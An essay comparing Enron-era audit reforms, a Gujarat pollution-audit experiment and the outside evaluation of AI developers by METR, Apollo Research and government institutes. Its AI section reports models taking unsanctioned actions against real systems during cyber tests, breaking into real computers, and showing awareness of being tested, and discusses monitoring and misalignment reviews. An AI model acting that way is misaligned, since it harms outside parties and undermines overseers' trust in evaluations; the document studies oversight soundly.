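Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, a month after WorldCom disclosed its fraud. POGO, the Washington watchdog group, doubts that Enron's collapse would have been enough without WorldCom's. (Michael Oxley, one of the Act's two sponsors, had also signed the April letter.) The Congressional Research Service's *Auditing and Its Regulators* lists its main provisions for auditors as a new oversight board, a ban on certain consulting, and the rotation of partners. Each of the Act's rules answers a recognizable failure at Andersen:

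| Rule | Failure it addressed | What it left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors may not sell audit clients certain services, including bookkeeping, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems | Andersen did internal auditing and consulting for Enron alongside the audit | Tax work and other services, if the audit committee approves them in advance |
| The lead partner and the reviewing partner must leave an audit after five years | Partners grew close to clients and had to defend their own earlier decisions | The firm can keep the client indefinitely |
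| A firm may not audit a company if the chief executive or a top finance officer worked on its audit in the past year | Enron's chief accounting officer and dozens of its accountants came from Andersen | Less senior jobs, and any job after a year |
| An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor | Enron's managers got Carl Bass taken off their company's affairs | The company's money still pays for the audit |
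| The chief executive and chief financial officer must certify the accounts, and risk prison if they knowingly certify false ones | Top managers could blame subordinates or the auditor | Managers who commit fraud may be willing to sign as well |
| The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects and disciplines audit firms | Firms reviewed one another, and the SEC took six years to punish Andersen's Enron partners | Inspectors see only some audits, after the firm has given its opinion |

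The five-year limit would not have removed David Duncan in time, because Enron collapsed in his fifth year on the audit. Under the limit, he would have known that a successor was coming, and a new partner can admit an old mistake more easily than the person who made it. But the successor would have worked for the same firm and had the same interest in keeping Enron as a client. Robert Conway, a former audit partner quoted by POGO, wrote in 2020 that a partner's job security still came mainly from his or her list of clients.

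In January 2002, Arthur Levitt urged senators to stop auditors from advising on how to structure transactions such as Enron's special purpose entities (Levitt 2002, *Opening Statement by Arthur Levitt*). This advice did more harm at Enron than any other consulting work, but the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's ban on consulting has no separate category for it. Some of it might fall under the Act's bans on valuation and investment banking services.

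Officers' certificates add a criminal penalty for breaking the kind of promise that WorldCom's executives had already been breaking in their quarterly letters to Andersen. The threat of prison may deter some people who would lie in a letter to an auditor, and the certificates make the others easier to prosecute.

The audit committee's new role probably matters more. An auditor can risk annoying the chief accountant if someone else decides whether to rehire the firm. But giving Enron's audit committee the power to hire Andersen would have changed little unless its members had also become more curious about their auditor.

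Auditors can easily outlast the one-year waiting period. J. Edward Ketz, an accounting scholar whom POGO quotes, considers it too short because companies hire the auditors who "played ball" with them. If he is right, an ambitious auditor has a reason to be lenient long before any job offer.

### Do inspections improve audits?

Before 2002 the big accounting firms checked one another's work. Deloitte & Touche gave Andersen a clean report around the end of 2001, as Enron was collapsing. The PCAOB replaced this system with inspectors of its own. Every year they visit firms with more than 100 public clients, and they visit smaller ones at least every three years. The inspectors choose some of the firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. Most of the PCAOB's money comes from a levy on public companies, so companies pay for the inspectors as well as the auditors, but they can't choose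 the inspectors or withhold the money.

Inspectors would have found many problems in Andersen's audits. They could have noticed the missing list of WorldCom's top-side entries, or the alleged lack of any test of Chewco in the files, without knowing what either gap concealed. Project Nahanni would have been harder to catch, because Andersen understood the deal but judged it badly.

The PCAOB publishes the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. Across all firms it was 29 percent in 2020, 46 percent in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. At the four largest US firms it was 26 percent in 2023 and 20 percent in 2024. These figures overstate the problem in ordinary audits, because inspectors tend to pick risky ones, and the accounts can be correct even when the auditor gathered too little evidence. The rise to 2023 may reflect worse audits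 or tougher inspectors. Even so, firms that knew an inspector might read their files signed many opinions without enough evidence to support them.

Foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States are supposed to accept PCAOB inspections, but some governments, including China's, kept the inspectors out. In a study published in 2016, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors who could be inspected with those who couldn't. Auditors who could be inspected gave more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of managed earnings. The countries may have differed in other ways, and all three measures are imperfect, but all three suggest that inspection improves audits.

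Misconduct at KPMG is another sign that inspections matter. POGO recounts that senior people at the firm improperly obtained confidential information about which of its audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG admitted the facts in 2019 and paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams. They would have had little reason to take such risks if inspections had no consequences. The case also shows that a spot check loses much of its value when the auditor knows in advance which audit will be checked.

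POGO considers the reforms inadequate partly because auditors gave little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. This criticism is fair to the extent that auditors approve a bank's accounts, which include the value of its loans, but an audit opinion does not promise that the bank will survive.

### The PCAOB in late 2026

The PCAOB has survived an attempt to abolish it. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have transferred its work to the SEC, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the proposal did not qualify for the special procedure the bill relied on.

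The board has since changed a good deal. Its chief auditor, Barbara Vanich, was due to leave in July 2026 after 17 years there (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB chief auditor to depart*). In August it was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it set up five units in its enforcement division, called strategic risk, super intelligence, global network firm, non-affiliated firm and international (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The new units suggest that the PCAOB still means to punish bad audits. Closing the investor office is harder to reconcile with the board's purpose, because audits are supposed to protect investors.

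QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, takes effect on 15 December 2026 (Hagy, 2026, *PCAOB shares Q&A on QC 1000*). It covers the kind of internal control that failed at Andersen when the Houston partners overrode the PSG. The PCAOB can use the standard to judge a firm's internal system as well as individual audits, but the firm still designs and runs that system.

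### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

None of these reforms tested what happens when the company can no longer choose its auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, conducted with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private firm visited in three seasons, measured pollution in the plant's air and water, and sent the results to the regulator. The plant chose the firm and paid it. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analyzing the samples properly would have cost a typical textile plant about 40,000 rupees. Auditors who charged so little were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

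The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A central pool of money raised for the study paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. This covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
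3. Engineers from independent colleges returned without warning to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. The typical repeat visit, or backcheck, came ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

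Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare both groups' audit reports with what the plants were emitting.

Under the old system the reports were largely fiction. For airborne particles, auditors placed 73 percent of plants just under the legal limit, at between 75 and 100 percent of it. The engineers found only 19 percent there, and 59 percent over the limit. A reading just under the limit is a sensible thing to invent, because it satisfies the law without looking too good. The results for all pollutants together, worked out from the researchers' estimates, were roughly these:

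| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' reports | 85 percent | 67 percent |
| Backchecks | 56 percent | 62 percent |
| Gap (false reports of compliance) | 29 percent | 5 percent |

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80 percent, but auditors under the new system still reported suspiciously many particle readings just below the limit.

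In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more violations at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the result can't be due to better or more honest firms joining the experiment. Since the arrangement of the work changed what the firms reported, a similar change might also reduce unconscious bias, which may be hard to remove with money because people can't notice it. But much of the false reporting in Gujarat was probably deliberate, so the experiment is a weaker test of unconscious bias than of dishonesty.

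The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which makes sense because the regulator saved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The size of the average effect depends on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

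Duflo and colleagues could not say how much each of the four parts contributed, because every plant under the new rules got all four and there were too few plants to test them separately. The parts also depend on each other. A flat fee from a pool achieves little if the plant can still pick a lenient auditor, and random assignment achieves little if the fee is too low to pay for the tests. Without backchecks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, or secretly accept money from the plant.

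The pollution that auditors reported at these plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy in the second year, with no such jump at the other plants. This suggests that rewarding accuracy added to the effect of assignment and backchecks. But this part of the evidence is not experimental, so something else could have changed at the same time.

The researchers tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300. They followed the system for only two years and warned that the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

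### Should companies have to change audit firms?

Levitt asked the Senate to consider making companies replace their audit firm every five to seven years, so that "fresh and skeptical eyes" would look at the numbers. Congress required only that audit partners rotate, and ordered a study of mandatory firm rotation. The General Accounting Office did the study and in 2003 advised against requiring firm rotation for the time being. The PCAOB raised the idea again in 2011 and dropped it after the House voted in 2013 to forbid such a requirement. The European Union requires companies to change audit firms, generally after ten years, though member states may allow extensions.

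Opponents of term limits for auditors argue that a new auditor needs time to learn a large company's business and is most likely to miss something in its first years. The large audit firms told the General Accounting Office that a first-year audit would cost over 20 percent more than later ones. The firms had an interest in a high estimate, because the industry has long opposed term limits, according to POGO, but learning a client's books does take time. There are also only four very large audit firms, so a global company that buys consulting from two of the others may have just one alternative to its present auditor.

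Years with the client did not help Andersen much at WorldCom, however, since it still had not seen the general ledger. An audit firm that knows it will hand over its files to a competitor also has a reason to keep them in order. The higher rate of fraud exposed at Andersen's former clients is only weak evidence for rotation, because people other than the new auditors were also looking for fraud at those companies.

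A deeper weakness of rotation is that the company still chooses the next firm. An auditor who must leave in five years has less to lose by being strict with that client, but a reputation for strictness may put off other clients. Gujarat's old rules barred an audit firm from checking the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator disqualify auditors who cheated, but neither rule prevented the false reports. The regulator seldom acted on audits it did not believe, so a better-enforced limit might have worked better, but the three-year limit was not enough by itself.

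### Should someone else assign the auditor?

POGO suggests that a regulator, a stock exchange or an insurance company could assign auditors. An insurer that had promised to compensate investors for false accounts would risk its own money if it chose a poor auditor. Evidence from credit ratings supports changing who pays. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two rating agencies that judged the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business to lose.

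Critics of having a regulator assign auditors worry that it would pick badly or favor political friends, and that an auditor with a guaranteed client would have no reason to work hard. A company may also know better than any official which firm understands its industry. Random selection from a list of qualified firms would deal with favoritism, and a separate list for each industry would preserve some expertise. Duflo and colleagues accept that learning a company's books takes time, and suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year. The objection about effort is harder to answer. The Gujarat experiment addressed it by checking the auditors' readings and paying them for accuracy.

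That solution is hard to copy in accounting. An engineer can take another water sample at the same pipe ten days later. Repeating the audit of a company like Enron would cost millions of dollars, and two honest auditors might still disagree about whether a deal met GAAP. PCAOB inspectors mostly review what the first auditor did, so they can catch an unsupported opinion more easily than a wrong one.

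But some accounting questions can be checked more directly, much as a water sample can be tested. WorldCom's false assets were easy to spot in the ledger, so a second auditor could have found them if it had the right to pick large entries at random and see the bill behind each one. An assigned auditor with a fixed fee might still have sampled from the wrong list of projects, as Andersen did.

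## Who checks the figures AI developers report, and who pays the checkers?

WorldCom's line costs could be checked against bills, but the figures AI developers now publish about their own research cannot. In late 2026, a few outside groups examine some of these figures, mostly on terms they negotiate with the developers.

### The 26 percent and the 90 percent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published two of the most quoted figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August. In an October securities filing, Anthropic stated that Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September.

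The method behind the 26 percent had four steps, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report:

1. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July.
2. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how Anthropic carried out each kind of task and how much of it AI did.
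4. A separate Claude model graded the work on a scale designed by Epoch AI, a research organization. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, where AI needs no human at all.

Work counts as "led" by Claude when AI does most of the task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. This is one level below full autonomy, which no work reached. More than 90 percent of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI. In February, Claude had led less than 1 percent.

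That jump is large, but a share like this can rise sharply when many tasks pass the same threshold at about the same time. If Claude was already close to "leading" a quarter of the tasks in February, a modest improvement could have produced most of the increase.

A bigger weakness is that one Claude model graded another's work, which is a form of the self-review problem. Both models may miss the same things, such as the hour an engineer spent fixing a draft before anyone recorded the task as finished.

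It isn't obvious whether Anthropic would prefer the number to be too high or too low. A high figure may impress investors, but it also alarms people who fear that AI will soon improve itself without human control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the 26 percent in a list of criticisms of the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that it was ordinary business.

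The 90 percent figure measures something narrower, a share of code, so it depends on what counts as a contribution and who gets credit when an engineer rewrites Claude's draft. Anthropic has also varied its wording. Its *When AI builds itself*, from June, put Claude's share of merged code at over 80 percent. In August the company wrote of a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). All three may describe the same measure rising over time, but readers can't be sure without a fixed definition.

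Even an exact count would reveal little about the speed of research. A post from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, argued in October 2025 that engineers whose AI writes 90 percent of their code are probably less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. This fits Anthropic's August statement, reported by Benzinga, that it thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

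When Anthropic published the 26 percent figure, it was still planning to bring in evaluators from several organizations to monitor "key metrics such as the ones in this piece". Some of the other metrics would be much easier to verify. Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions by its AI agents in August and reported that a monitoring system had blocked about 0.002 percent of them. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 went to a human reviewer. An outsider with access to the logs could recount these, whereas checking the 26 percent means judging thousands of tasks again.

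### What the financial auditor covers

A financial auditor's opinion covers the accounts, which do not include the share of code written by an AI. Under PCAOB standards, the auditor should also read the rest of an annual report and consider whether it conflicts with the accounts. The auditor need not verify that other material, and nothing in a balance sheet would contradict a false figure about code.

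When a company sells shares to the public, the underwriters (the banks that handle the sale) usually ask the auditor for a "comfort letter" about other numbers in the filing. Auditing standards largely limit that letter to figures from accounting records under the company's financial controls, so a count taken from a code repository would not normally qualify.

In guidance issued in 2020, the SEC told companies that publish operating metrics to define them, explain how they calculate them and disclose any significant change in method. It did not require anyone outside the company to check the figures.

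Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in a registered offering can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact when it took effect. They don't have to prove that the company knew the statement was untrue. Directors, the officers who signed and the underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement. The auditor is liable only for the part it certified.

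If the 90 percent figure were materially false, investors could therefore sue Anthropic and its underwriters, but they would have no claim against its auditor over that sentence. The underwriters have the strongest legal reason of any outsider to test the figure, but they earn their fees by selling the shares and don't publish what they find.

Estimates are harder to challenge than counts. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement merely because it proves wrong, though a company can be liable if leaving out facts about the basis for the opinion makes it misleading. Investors who sue over an estimate published only on a company's website usually have to rely on the general antifraud rule, which requires them to prove that the company meant to deceive them or was reckless.

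Once a company's shares are publicly traded, its officers must also sign the certificates that Sarbanes-Oxley introduced, which cover the whole of each annual and quarterly report, not just the accounts.

### The outside evaluators

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has published more work on these questions than any other evaluator. It is funded by donations and has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations. On its website, METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners, and acknowledges that companies have given it access to models and free usage. Unlike Andersen at Enron, METR therefore has no fee to lose. But it needs a company's invitation to examine private evidence, so a developer that disliked its findings could still end the work.

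Anthropic widened METR's access in October 2026. Сизов (2026) reported in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up the right to veto what they publish, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

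Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists criteria for evaluators, including expertise and independence. Evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic named two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. Accenture, formerly Andersen Consulting, also has a commercial partnership with Anthropic, announced in December 2025, to help businesses adopt Claude. Whether this makes Accenture financially dependent on Anthropic depends on the partnership's size relative to Accenture's business, which is very large. Accenture would find it harder to satisfy a rule requiring evaluators to appear independent, as financial auditors must.

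Anthropic has compared the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Staff also move between AI companies and METR. *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) announced a move to METR.

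The point about authority is the most serious, because a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. The social ties are also a concern, but METR's published reviews of Anthropic are often harsh, which is some evidence that those ties have not stopped it from criticizing the company. People who come from a developer also know where to look for problems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported a different reservation from Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

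Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023, tests whether models deceive their users or developers. Charitable grants funded it at first. Developers choose it and typically give it access to a model shortly before release, and its results often appear first in the developer's own report on the model. In early 2026, according to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of that model because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was being tested. Apollo's decision resembles an auditor's disclaimer of opinion, but Anthropic still released the model.

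OpenAI described its terms for outside testers in November 2025. It offers them payment or free use of its models, says that no payment depends on the result, and checks their reports for confidential information and factual accuracy before publication.

Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which are both government bodies. Their access to unreleased models has rested mainly on voluntary agreements with developers. The British institute has shown that it will publish bad news, even when the news embarrasses the institute too. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise with the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute had left internet access on, and in nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. The institute published its report on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment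 assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) followed in October.

| Evaluator | Who funds it | Who chooses it | Access | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donors; developers supply free model use | The developer invites it | From a single written report to staff-like access | A veto under some agreements; redactions only under Anthropic's October terms |
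| Apollo Research | Began on charitable grants; some developers offer testers payment | The developer invites it | Usually a model shortly before release | Varies by contract; results often appear in the developer's report |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | British taxpayers | The developer agrees to testing | Models before and after release, sometimes without safeguards | Set by agreements; the institute has published its own incident report |
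| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US) | American taxpayers | The developer agrees to testing | Some models before release | Set by agreements |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant private access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. They proposed four levels of assurance and placed the best current practice at the first. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they judged the top two levels not yet feasible. Several contributors work for METR or Apollo, which would gain from more demand for audits, but here they were describing the limits of their own work.

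### METR's review of October 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) set out the company's case that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, based its case on eight claims. These included claims that the models probably lacked strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that Anthropic's safeguards would probably limit the harm if such misalignment did exist. The section also included Claude's review of the argument.

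Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called the review relatively lightweight. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, because METR had agreed to do it before the company offered staff-like access. They could compare the company's conclusions with the evidence it presented, but they did not inspect the underlying records.

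Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and changed none of its conclusions. METR's policy is to refuse payment, so any pressure on this review would have come from the veto and the prospect of future access rather than from a fee.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low as of July. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its efforts to train good behavior. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one arose. The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and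 these made the reviewers think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought.

METR's reviewers accepted the conclusion but rejected much of the support for it, and they told readers both. An audit opinion in the usual form could not have conveyed this. A reader who learned only that METR "agreed" would have missed the criticism of the support, which is the more useful part because the main reason for the reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

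### METR's checks on automated research

In May 2026, METR (2026) also published a review of Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It also found that Anthropic had wrongly counted one missing answer as a "no".

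One answer counts for more in a small sample, and readers of the published summary could not have spotted it. METR also doubted that staff can judge their own speed. In an experiment it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20 percent faster, when the tools had made them 19 percent slower. Those tools are long out of date, but the experiment is still a reason to distrust estimates based on what people say about their own work.

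METR concluded that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the original report. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

METR published two more documents on 5 November, after gaining much greater access. In one, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR, an outsider that had seen private data, disagreed with a reported finding. It thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

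The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), comes closest to an outside check on the subject of the 26 percent. It addressed the broader question of how far AI is speeding up research at the company. Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This doesn't contradict the company's August statement, which compared its pace with what it would have been without AI. A comparison with the previous year can also reflect added staff and computing power.

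Readers must take much of the assessment on trust. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR described Anthropic's redaction power as covering any non-public information, which is wider than the narrow categories in Anthropic's October announcement. Either this assessment ran on different terms or the categories were broad in practice. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

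Some redactions do less damage. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it marked in the text, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

Outside checks can also improve figures before the outsider reads anything. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in August, staff gathering transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

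Verifiers also need a clear claim to check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that talk of "auditing" is premature because developers do not make standardized statements about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. This objection applies more to a judgement that risk is low than to a count of code or blocked actions. The 26 percent figure falls somewhere in between, because it is a precise number that rests on thousands of judgements.

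### What the law requires

No American law described here requires a developer to hire an outside checker. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and its strictest rules apply to companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators took part in assessing it, though a developer could comply by reporting that none did. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that provision.

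SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also forbids large developers from misstating their compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

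A false figure for AI-led research may not break this rule. Anthropic treats automated research as a possible source of catastrophe in its risk reports, so a prosecutor could argue that the figure is a statement about catastrophic risk. The company could argue that it was describing how its staff work. Developers may also redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

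New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. They amended it in 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and an office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like SB 53, the amended Act requires disclosure but not an annual outside audit.

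The European Union comes closest to requiring outside checks. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models. A developer is exempt if it shows that the model is as safe as one that has already been through the process, or that it searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The developer still selects the evaluator, and the tests cover the model's risks, not the developer's statistics about its own research.

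The AI Act gives the European Commission stronger powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from these developers, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information in response to a formal request. If the Commission asked how much research AI performs, a false answer could bring a far larger fine than it would in California.

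Some developers in the United States have promised more than state laws require. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Under such a pledge, the company still picks the evaluator and negotiates the terms.

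## Would paid verifiers of AI developers repeat Andersen's failures?

METR takes no money from the AI developers it reviews, so it cannot fail in exactly the way Andersen did. But fees were only part of Andersen's problem. Its partners also judged structures they had helped design, overrode their own experts, gave way when clients refused them documents, and kept some of their worst doubts from the audit committee. Most of these conditions already exist in AI, some in a weaker form.

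### Dependence on a client

A large accounting firm can lose a client and find others, but AI verifiers have few potential clients. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, counts roughly five "frontier" labs, the developers of the most capable models. A verifier that audited all five for equal fees and did no other work would get 20 percent of its revenue from each. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often see a threat to independence once a client supplies 10 or 15 percent of revenue, though they concede that AI may need a higher threshold. To keep each lab below 10 percent, the verifier would have to earn more than half its revenue elsewhere.

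They also cite Enron as a warning about auditors who get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but Andersen got only about 0.6 percent of its worldwide revenue from Enron and would easily have passed a 10 percent test. The Houston office depended on Enron, and David Duncan's career depended on it most of all. A useful limit would therefore be based on how losing the developer as a client would affect the people who lead the work.

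A nonprofit such as METR depends on developers for access instead of fees, and if a developer shut it out, it might also lose some of its donors' support. Grants may create the opposite bias from Andersen's, since donors who worry about AI could prefer worrying results.

AI developers in the United States in one way have more power over their evaluators than Enron had over Andersen, because they can usually dismiss an evaluator without replacing it. If Enron had fired Andersen, securities law would have forced it to hire another auditor. But Enron could have turned to four other large firms, and few outsiders would have asked why it moved. METR has few equals, and Anthropic publicly announced METR's access, so ending the arrangement would attract attention.

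### Advice and overruled experts

Andersen billed Enron for work on the Raptors and then had to decide whether the accounting for them was right. An AI evaluator could end up in the same position without selling any consulting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that evaluators placed inside a developer should help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. If an evaluator finds a flaw in the training, the developer will naturally ask how to fix it. If the developer takes the advice, the evaluator's next review will cover a fix it suggested.

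Forbidding evaluators to suggest changes would waste what they know. A simpler precaution is to have someone else review the changes they propose. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between auditing and consulting, but they also expect auditors and developers to work together to fix problems before the results come out. That collaboration makes the boundaries harder to keep.

They also suggest that AI could summarize material too sensitive for auditors to read directly. If the developer's own model writes the summary, the auditor relies on the company's account of the evidence.

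Andersen's accounting experts in the PSG could only advise, and the partners who served Enron made the decisions. The audits that Brundage and colleagues describe would have a similar structure. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists, for example on biological weapons, as subcontractors. This is sensible because no single organization has all the skills and somebody has to write the conclusion. But a lead auditor who wants next year's contract could overrule a specialist, much as Duncan's team overruled Carl Bass. If lead auditors had to print any specialist's dissent in the report, readers would at least learn of the disagreement. For more demanding audits, Brundage and colleagues also want an oversight body that receives the unredacted report and can inspect the audit itself.

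Developers can also overrule the evaluator, as Anthropic in effect did when it released Claude Opus 4.6 after Apollo Research declined to give a formal assessment. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would require the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation to evaluate models before release, but the center could not block a model, and a developer could release the model if the center missed its deadline. A qualified audit opinion puts pressure on a company because lenders and investors react to it. It is not clear that anyone with money at stake reacts the same way to an AI evaluator's doubts.

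### Refused evidence and unheard warnings

Andersen approved Enron's accounts although Thomas Bauer never saw Chewco's documents, and WorldCom's although Melvin Dick's team never saw the company's ledger. AI evaluators often lack important evidence too, but for its November assessment METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted. METR also had the right to tell readers whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material, whereas Andersen did not tell WorldCom's shareholders or audit committee that it had not seen the ledger.

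It is more dangerous for a developer to withhold the evidence from the evaluator entirely. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors draw an adverse inference if a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. For instance, if a developer withheld the time records behind a figure, the auditor would treat the figure as unsupported.

Developers have some good reasons to refuse access. Their files may contain customers' data or research methods a rival would want, and the evaluator may also work for that rival. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose quick mediation of disputes over access. Without mediation, an evaluator can only accept the refusal or resign, and Andersen's record shows that accepting is easier.

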